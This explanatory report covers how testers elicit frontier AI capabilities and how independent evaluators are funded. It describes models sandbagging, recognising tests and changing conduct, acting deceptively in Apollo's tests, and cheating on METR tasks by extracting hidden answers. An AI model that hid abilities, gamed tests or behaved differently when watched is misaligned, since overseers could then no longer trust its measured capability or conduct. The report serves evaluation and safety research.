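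A model that repeatedly fails a task might still succeed with a prompt nobody has tried. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would lead it to perform well across a representative set of inputs. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. To test translation from French, for example, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French-English dictionary. Showing that a model lacks a capability in this sense is hard because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

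### How a gap hides a crossing

In an invented example, a company must act if a model can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of task. At its best the model would solve 54%, so it has crossed the threshold. The testers give it 100 tasks, and its score depends partly on which tasks they happened to choose. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 100, or about 5 percentage points. If the testers elicit the model perfectly, they can expect a score of 54%, but they will miss the crossing if chance lowers the score by more than 4 points, which happens about 21% of the time.

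Now suppose the testers' prompts are mediocre, so the model performs 6 points below its best. The expected score is 48%, so they notice the crossing only by luck and miss it about 66% of the time.

The usual remedy for a noisy measurement is more data. Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error to 2.5 points, with these effects on the chance of missing the crossing:

| | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
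|---|---|---|
| No elicitation gap | 21% | 5% |
| Gap of 6 points | 66% | 79% |

When testers fail to get a model's best performance, a larger test does worse, because more tasks reduce the noise but leave the bias. If a model could score 54% but testers got only 48% on 400 tasks, they would report a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, and the model's true best would lie outside it. This margin covers only chance variation in which tasks were sampled, so a reader can't infer from it how hard the testers tried.

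One response is a safety margin, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. If the company in the example acted at a measured 44%, the chance of a miss would return to about 21% with 100 tasks and 5% with 400. But a lower alarm would also cause more false alarms. A model whose best is 48%, below the threshold, would set it off about 79% of the time if the testers gave it 100 tasks and elicited it perfectly. The right margin depends on the size of the gap, which nobody knows.

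The margin must also cover improvements made after the test. METR (2024) pointed out that reckless outsiders, as well as the developer, could make these improvements, particularly if the outsiders had stolen the model. A loosely worded margin, like the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, is easier to shrink when a result is inconvenient.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

Better prompts are the easiest way to narrow the gap. Testers can show the model a few solved examples or tell it to break a problem into steps. They can also give it tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put all such gains on one scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match each technique's improvement through training alone. By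 their estimate, most of the techniques they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

| Technique | Worth at least this increase in training compute | One-off cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | 26 times, on one language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
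| Telling the model to think step by step | 9 times, on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | 20 times, on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Agent software that assigns sub-tasks to copies of the model | 10 times, on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a trained checker | 26 times, on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

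Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Their cost figures leave out human labour. Developers have since built some of these techniques into newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, describes models trained to reason before they answer, so telling them to think step by step probably adds much less now. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* nonetheless cites a five- to twentyfold range as a reason to elicit capabilities carefully.

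The software around a model, or "scaffold", still makes a large difference to its performance. A scaffold gives the model its task, runs the commands it issues and decides when it has finished. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five recent models on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, another made it write a complete plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5.

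Starace predicted, before collecting data, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. But on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured scaffolds, so testers can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the difference.

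Good scaffolds take engineers time to develop. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and used lighter elicitation for the rest. METR has published elicitation guidelines that it hopes a small, experienced team could follow within a month, though evaluators may have less time than that before a release.

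### More computing power and more attempts

Modern models can work on a problem for a long time, but many tests stop them early. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. A study led from the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), raised the limits far above usual. The researchers tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, allowing up to 999 submissions per task. They also used data from two hacking tests.

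The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average, though this figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, also gained about 12 points when the limit rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. A software benchmark that already had a generous limit gained 0.3 points, as did a medical benchmark.

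The hacking results matter most for tripwires. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this unusually high limit was too low to show the most they could do. With large token budgets, newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks. A company that kept the same budget every year could therefore underestimate its models by more each year.

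Extra submissions helped on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback increased the gain from repeated submissions from about 9 points to 25. Whether testers should allow such feedback depends on the danger they are testing for. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a pathogen may have no easy way to check an answer. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. That is reasonable for an upper estimate, but it overstates what a user who didn't know the answer would get.

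### Expert help

An expert can watch a model work and step in when it gets stuck for a trivial reason. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives refusals, infrastructure failures and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) as examples. This is feasible for a few tasks but not for hundreds. The paper argues that a few may be enough, because testers need large samples to estimate average performance but much smaller ones to find out what a model can do at its best.

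The expert's judgement then becomes part of the measurement. In its guidelines, METR tells testers to correct failures that would be easy to fix and to leave the real ones. It warns that mistakes here can push the result in either direction. For example, a tester who treats a real limitation as a glitch will overestimate the model. METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures were real. Such a list is stronger evidence of a limit than a low average score.

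### Further training and removing refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen looks much like one that can't. Testers therefore ask for a version without this training. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface. The developer must then guard a model that will help anyone with dangerous requests, and OpenAI says it has additional security controls to reduce the risk of theft.

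Removing refusals can change other behaviour. In Apollo Research's tests, which aimed to provoke deception, GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs and a version trained only to be helpful did so in 28%. Testers can use the helpful-only version to learn what a model can do, but they need the released version to learn how it tends to behave.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small number of examples) is usually the most powerful method. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so the main obstacles are access and good examples. Outside testers need either the model itself or a flexible service for training it, and METR thought it could probably have improved its agents significantly with either. A developer has both, but may have little desire to find a higher score.

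Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, so the result may not show what the model could do before. For some dangers this hardly matters, because a model's owner would want to know if thieves could steal it and add the missing skill with a week's training.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

The discussion so far has assumed that the model is trying its best. A model might instead underperform deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging". It could do so because of goals it acquired in training, or because its developer trained it to deceive inspectors. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the second possibility to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. Natural examples of sandbagging are scarce, so researchers build models that hide abilities and check whether testers can recover those abilities.

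Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure what a model could do, then tested how much of that performance other methods recovered without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one set of problems also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

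Reinforcement learning still often worked when the researchers had no good solutions to show the model but could recognise one. Fine-tuning did less well if many of the examples were wrong or the model couldn't imitate them properly. This could seriously limit fine-tuning at the highest thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for biology concerns highly dangerous new threats, and testers can hardly train a model on correct examples of something no one has made.

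*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and on models with a different lock, called circuit-breaking. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), prompting recovered the real ability of both kinds. Fine-tuning also worked, but activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

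Research in 2026 has partly restored confidence in steering. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that adjustments at carefully chosen places inside a model did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, with little more compute than it takes to run them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a similar method, which adjusts selected components of the model, on two models from the Hofstätter study. It reports that this reveals hidden ability while barely changing the accuracy of models that answer honestly. If so, testers could use it without worrying that they had taught the model the answers, though they would still need access to the model's internals.

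These experimenters knew that their models were underperforming. The testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did not, which made their problem more realistic. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

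In the first phase the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that the only model fit for release was Cedar, which was sandbagging on nearly everything. They were 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, but it was a copy of the weak, honest model they had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

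In the second phase, the testers had 80 more hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned on a single correct answer, saw Cedar's scores jump and identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one honest model, but still got only two out of five right overall. They ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. The researchers did this after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. Its password had raised the score by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the sandbagging.

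Honest models sometimes improved after training too, by 10 points in one case, which is why the testers found it so hard to tell them from sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removal may be enough for a tripwire, because a developer that trains every model on examples of the test before measuring it gets a better upper estimate whether or not the model was holding back. But the developer has to do this for each dangerous ability, because training Oak on other subjects left its hacking score unchanged.

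This evidence could overstate or understate how hard sandbagging is to counter. The makers of Cedar and Oak trained them directly to sandbag. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also resist retraining in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. Both sandbaggers also came from the same base model, and only one team tested them.

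Testers can also add random noise to a model. In theory, this will damage honest performance but may disrupt sandbagging and raise the score. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game. Scores rose by about 9% on average where models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, but the results overlapped too much to identify a sandbagger reliably.

### Models that recognise tests

To underperform only on tests, a model must be able to tell them from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models' ability to do this with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored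 highest in its family. Size may explain part of Anthropic's improvement, which runs from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked. A model may never consider the possibility during a task, but some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test, correctly guessed which benchmark it was. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Such figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

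It is less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one experiment, Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests in a model's written thoughts changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the written thoughts of openly available reasoning models and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which might explain the disagreement.

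Most of this research concerns conduct, such as whether a model deceives people, which is probably harder to measure reliably than capability. An alignment evaluation is invalid if the model behaves well because it suspects a test, but that suspicion invalidates a capability evaluation only if the model deliberately does badly. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. This fits Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

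### Cheating and the GPT-5 assurance checklist

Models can also score too high. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it can complete half of the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

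| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The standard method may underestimate the model, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR could not settle this from its own test without information from OpenAI, so it relied on other benchmark scores the company had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

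METR had prepared for this problem a year earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5 over three weeks. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the trend. An automated monitor searched the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But when METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. Once it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined these tests on purpose.

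It therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", which asked for facts about the model that METR could not establish from outside. OpenAI summarised the assumptions and some of its answers in the system card:

- METR assumed that GPT-5's training had not encouraged it to hide relevant information or to make the evaluation misleading in some other way. OpenAI replied that relevant capabilities were not artificially suppressed, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
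- METR assumed there was no reason to expect a large jump in the ability to sandbag or to sabotage research. OpenAI replied that the capabilities METR had measured were consistent with the growth in training compute, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR supposed.
- METR assumed that its results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI replied that it knew of nothing that would directly contradict them, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

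The last answer is directly relevant to the elicitation gap, because the developer's own researchers can know whether it has a much better scaffold, while outsiders with three weeks can't. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

The checklist answers are still assertions by the company under test. The answer about elicitation could also be honest but wrong if nobody at OpenAI had yet found the better technique. The public cannot see exactly what OpenAI promised because METR redacted the specific wording. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But the checklist commits OpenAI to particular claims, so if one later proved false, METR would know which of its conclusions to withdraw.

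METR also added a safety margin. It expected its conclusions about GPT-5 to hold for a better model, as long as the improvement was no greater than that from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. It needed the margin partly because some of the risks it studied arise when a company uses a model internally or someone steals it, and the best time to guard against those risks had passed before METR received access.

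OpenAI supplied updated answers to a later METR questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. By then METR was worried that if future models misbehaved less, an evaluation before release could not show, even with a questionnaire, whether they had improved or had learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that an evaluator would need "deep access to internal systems" to find out.

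## Who pays the testers, and what ties do they have to developers?

One reason to use outside evaluators is that they have less to lose from a bad result than the developer does, though many still have some stake in it. Some charge the developer for their work or take donations from people who own its shares, and most know people who work there. Each of these ties is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, personal or professional stake that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does.

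### How a tie could bias a finding

An evaluator can be biased without falsifying anything, because testing involves many choices on which competent people disagree. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. METR published all of them, but an evaluator that preferred one estimate could have published only that one and reasonably defended the choice.

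| Tie | How it could bias a finding | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator wants to please the client | For the developer |
| Hope of repeat work | A harsh report could cost the evaluator its next contract | For the developer |
| Free computing or model access | The evaluator's other work comes to depend on something the developer can withdraw | For the developer |
| Other business with the developer | A bad result could hurt products that the evaluator sells or uses | For the developer |
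| Donors who hold the developer's shares | The evaluator avoids findings that would cost its donors money | For the developer |
| Investment by a competitor | A part-owner of the evaluator gains if the developer looks bad | Against the developer |
| Staff equity | Evaluators who own the developer's shares lose money if the price falls | For the developer |
| Past jobs | Former employees may feel loyalty or resentment, or share the company's assumptions | Either |
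| Prospective jobs | The evaluator avoids offending a possible employer | Usually for the developer |
| Friendships | People are slow to suspect those they like | Usually for the developer |

A contract can address an evaluator's conflict of interest over fees more easily than its conflict over repeat work. If the developer must pay whatever the result, the evaluator can't lose that fee by reporting bad news, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. There are only a handful of large developers, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose a good part of its market.

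A developer can also get favourable results without influencing anybody, by hiring evaluators whose methods or opinions already suit it. The published findings would then favour the developer even if every evaluator were sincere.

Money can affect which questions evaluators study as well as how they answer them. In 2024 Anthropic invited outside groups to propose new evaluations. The Stack reported that successful applicants would build a pilot within a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished test. The groups could also distribute or sell their tests to others. Such a programme does not necessarily distort scores, but it gives a developer some say over what evaluators in a young field measure.

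### Accenture and Anthropic

The largest known arrangement of this kind combines several of these ties. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that the consulting firm Accenture would provide it with embedded evaluators. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

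Anthropic pays its embedded evaluator directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said that money from a pooled fund or a government would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic's candor doesn't make the evaluator any less dependent on its client, though the arrangement may still be better than waiting for another source. There were also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they must report it, so the two companies had to work out most of the details themselves.

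Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them as "committing" the money, which is firmer than Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic's $1 billion is not simply a fee for evaluating Claude, since it is meant to build capacity in the field and Accenture is putting in as much.

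Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year. That is a large sum for AI evaluation, but only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could lose the whole contract with little effect on its revenue, which gives it a kind of independence that a small evaluator with one big client lacks. The loss might matter much more to Faculty's staff. Investors also seem to have thought the contract mattered, since Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading following the announcement.

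Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably the more serious conflict. Nine months earlier, as Anthropic (2025) announced, the companies had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on the model, and the companies agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new products for its clients. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was described in a quotation in TechInformed as the tool's largest deployment ever. In September 2026, Stanciuc still described Accenture as the tool's largest deployment.

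Accenture therefore buys Claude, sells services built on it and assesses whether it is safe. It advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude sometimes sabotaged its users' code, Accenture's clients would want to know whether their own code was affected, and some would stop buying. The evaluators could foresee this loss of business without any pressure from Anthropic, and a ban on fees that depend on the result would not change that.

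Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that has installed AI in many industries knows how businesses use it. That is a reasonable argument, but Accenture gained part of that experience through the same relationship that creates its conflict of interest. Accenture also has reasons to be strict. Its clients would blame it for missing a serious flaw, and it doesn't depend on Claude alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If Claude did badly, Accenture could move some clients to OpenAI's models, although it would still have spent a lot on training people to use Claude.

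None of this shows that Accenture has softened a finding. Embedding an evaluator changes what it can see, but not necessarily its incentives. Those incentives also depend heavily on how well Accenture separates Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude, including whether the sales side has any influence over the evaluators' pay or promotion.

### METR: donations and free tokens

METR has gone furthest among the well-known evaluators in refusing developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This rules out a potentially very large source of money, since many of those employees own valuable shares and care about AI safety.

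As worded, the rule covers only employees, so a former employee or an outside investor who owned the same shares could still donate. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises large donors. An employee could presumably give to such a fund without directing the money to METR, and the fund's managers could then decide to give it to METR.

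METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) gives METR's share as about $17 million of the roughly $38 million for a joint programme with the research organisation RAND. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. An organisation with that much money promised can withstand losing the goodwill of one donor, and probably of several.

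METR says in *Why donate?* that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. How many of those donors it could lose and still operate depends on how evenly the money is spread. Its funding page lists many supporters but not how much each gave, so readers can't tell whether one of them provides 5% of the budget or half of it. Epoch AI discloses more: its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can see that Epoch depends heavily on one foundation, which is useful to know even if the foundation never interferes.

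METR does accept "significant free tokens" for the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens for testing a developer's own model are hard to object to, since METR would otherwise have to pay the developer to test it. Tokens for general engineering are closer to a gift. They save METR money on work unrelated to the donor, and a company that took offence at a report could withdraw them.

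METR could probably pay for its free tokens if it had to, but it could not buy access to unreleased models, which only their developers can provide. An evaluator that offended OpenAI might keep its staff and donors but have no new OpenAI models to evaluate. Evaluators that charge fees depend on developers for access just as much.

In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any remaining conflicts in the relevant assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the test METR's staff are to apply. They are to write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed, then ask whether publishing all of it would give a reasonable person outside METR "materially less trust in the assessment".

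This test is demanding if METR applies it honestly, because it covers conflicts that look bad as well as those METR thinks could change a result. It also rightly takes into account the person's role, since a conflict matters more in someone who wrote the conclusions than in someone who maintained the servers. But METR itself has to judge how a reasonable outsider would see the conflict, and people tend to assume that outsiders would think well of them.

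METR has disclosed that one of its evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic, one of the companies under assessment. The evaluator might hesitate to embarrass a potential employer, or might want to impress it with a sharp finding. Readers who know about the conflict can allow for it, but they have no good way of knowing how much to allow. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would have removed the conflict, but it would also have left a small organisation with one fewer person to do the work. This kind of conflict will probably recur, since AI companies want to hire people with the skills that make a good evaluator.

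### Apollo, Goodfire, Irregular and SecureBio

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries in which specialists earn a living from their work. This approach has some merit, because an evaluator that charges the full price doesn't owe the developer a favour or need to please donors.

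Apollo has rules to limit the resulting conflicts. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of Apollo's evaluations of it. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

These rules deal well with conflicts of interest from staff equity and from the fee for a single job, but they do less about repeat work. Most of Apollo's system-card assessments have been for OpenAI. If Apollo charged its usual price for them, losing OpenAI as a client would seriously hurt Apollo's finances, even though no single payment depended on a finding. Apollo has nonetheless reported a lot of deception in OpenAI's models.

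Goodfire assesses OpenAI, but Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was among several investors in the $50 million funding round Goodfire announced in April 2025. If Goodfire published a damaging report on OpenAI, one of its shareholders might benefit. Goodfire may also want future business from OpenAI, which would give it an incentive to be lenient. There is no reason to expect these two pressures to cancel out.

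The size of Anthropic's stake matters because a small minority investor usually can't give orders to a company's researchers. Anthropic's investment would also gain more value from Goodfire's success than from one bad report on OpenAI. Goodfire had announced the investment before OpenAI gave it access, so OpenAI could have known about it. The larger risk may be to trust in Goodfire's findings. If Goodfire found something alarming, OpenAI's defenders could point to the investment instead of answering the finding.

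In September 2025, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which had also invested in OpenAI, co-led an $80 million investment in Irregular, a testing company that works for AI developers. An investor that owns part of both the tester and the company being tested has some interest in lenient reports, though it would also lose if the tester became known for writing them.

SecureBio is a nonprofit that has received grants from Coefficient Giving. Nonprofits can charge developers for tests just as companies can, so its nonprofit status doesn't show how it is paid for a particular test.

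### The criticism of donors and personnel

In the autumn of 2026, two critics questioned whether METR's refusal of company money proves its independence, as its supporters often claim. SE Gyges published a post in September titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* In November, Joe Bak-Coleman, a social scientist, made a broader case against the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had just published an open letter calling on companies to use "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators.

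Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. In this view, putting a charity between a developer's investors and the evaluator doesn't remove the investors' influence. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid for the environmental inspectors.

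#### What the records show about donors

Part of this is possible to check. Anthropic named the main investors in its first large funding round when it announced the round in May 2021, and it named later investors in the same way. Comparing those names with METR's list of supporters gives at least three links:

| Supporter named by METR | Link to an investor in Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, its main funder, led the 2021 round |
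| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, its co-founder, invested in the 2021 round |
| Individuals from Jane Street | Jane Street, the trading firm, invested in a September 2025 round |

Dustin Moskovitz also invested in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which funds Epoch AI and many other organisations in the field. METR's list does not include Coefficient Giving.

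Bak-Coleman is therefore right that some of the same people have backed Anthropic and its evaluators. The records don't show what stakes these investors hold today, or how much of METR's money comes from them. Other supporters on METR's list, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, have no obvious stake of this kind. METR can't claim to be wholly free of Anthropic's investors, but it would be wrong to say that they control its funding.

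A donor's shares in a developer might influence an evaluator that the donor funds. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual grant. But for this to bias the report, the evaluator would have to know about the shares, expect the donor to object and need the money badly enough to care. An evaluator with more donors is less likely to need any one of them that badly.

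Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and thinks it misses the structural point. The reply has some force, because a donor who has given the shares away no longer gets richer when they rise. But the charity does, and it then has more to give. If it funds evaluators, they have a small indirect interest in the developer's success.

#### Jobs and friendships

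The evidence on personnel is more mixed. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. His roles connect two evaluators to each other, not to a developer. That is a reason to doubt that METR and Transluce would give fully independent opinions, but weak evidence that either favours an AI company.

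Another example of the revolving door is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley has worked for OpenAI, a research centre at Georgetown University and Longview Philanthropy. But in 2025 Hedley helped organise a public campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself, so a past job at a company is a poor guide to whether someone will defend it.

Holden Karnofsky, whose papers supplied much of the vocabulary of tripwires, joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. In 2022 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and then led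 AI safety work at the US government's safety institute, which tests Anthropic's models.

These ties are public, and several are now old. They are what one would expect in a field that a few dozen people started, many of whom knew one another before there was any money in it. They are still a problem, because people who have been colleagues for a decade tend to assume good faith in one another, and evaluators sometimes need to assume bad faith. Longtime colleagues may also overlook the same dangers, so that nobody in the group thinks to test for them.

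Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public can regard these groups as legitimate overseers, which depends partly on appearances. Even an entirely fair evaluator might fail to reassure people who learn who funds it. This is a sound argument against asking the public to take evaluators' independence on trust, but we can't use it to judge whether a particular report is wrong.

### How good are the replies?

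One defence of the present arrangements, which is largely true, is that few outsiders have the skill to test these models. Many people who understand frontier AI have worked at a developer, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI. Barring former employees of developers would exclude some of the best evaluators and leave the work to people a developer could fool more easily.

But this defence covers some ties better than others. Testers can't undo a past job with a developer, whereas their organisation can usually reassign someone who is applying to work for one. A shortage of skill also doesn't justify having the developer pay. It might explain why Anthropic wanted Faculty's engineers, but not why Anthropic should pay them.

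Another reply is that donors have different motives from clients. A client buys a report and may want it to show that a product is safe. Donors to METR receive no product, and many give because they worry about AI. Those donors would probably be more annoyed by a whitewash than by a frightening result. Donations are therefore a better source of money than fees if the concern is bias towards the developer.

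Donations bring a different risk, which critics of company funding tend to neglect. An evaluator whose donors fear catastrophe may have an incentive to find signs of it, or at least to avoid saying that a danger has turned out to be small. Alarm about AI also brings evaluators more attention and money. The same organisation could face both risks. METR, for example, might be reluctant to accuse Anthropic's staff of bad faith and also too ready to think the technology is dangerous.

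Evaluators also point out that they disclose their ties, and some do so unusually well. We know about the job talks, for example, because METR disclosed them. Disclosure works less well when it comes late. Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's money but made this public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known. Epoch later said that it should have been more open and that its contract had restricted what it could reveal. The score may have been accurate, but the late disclosure gave people an avoidable reason to doubt it.

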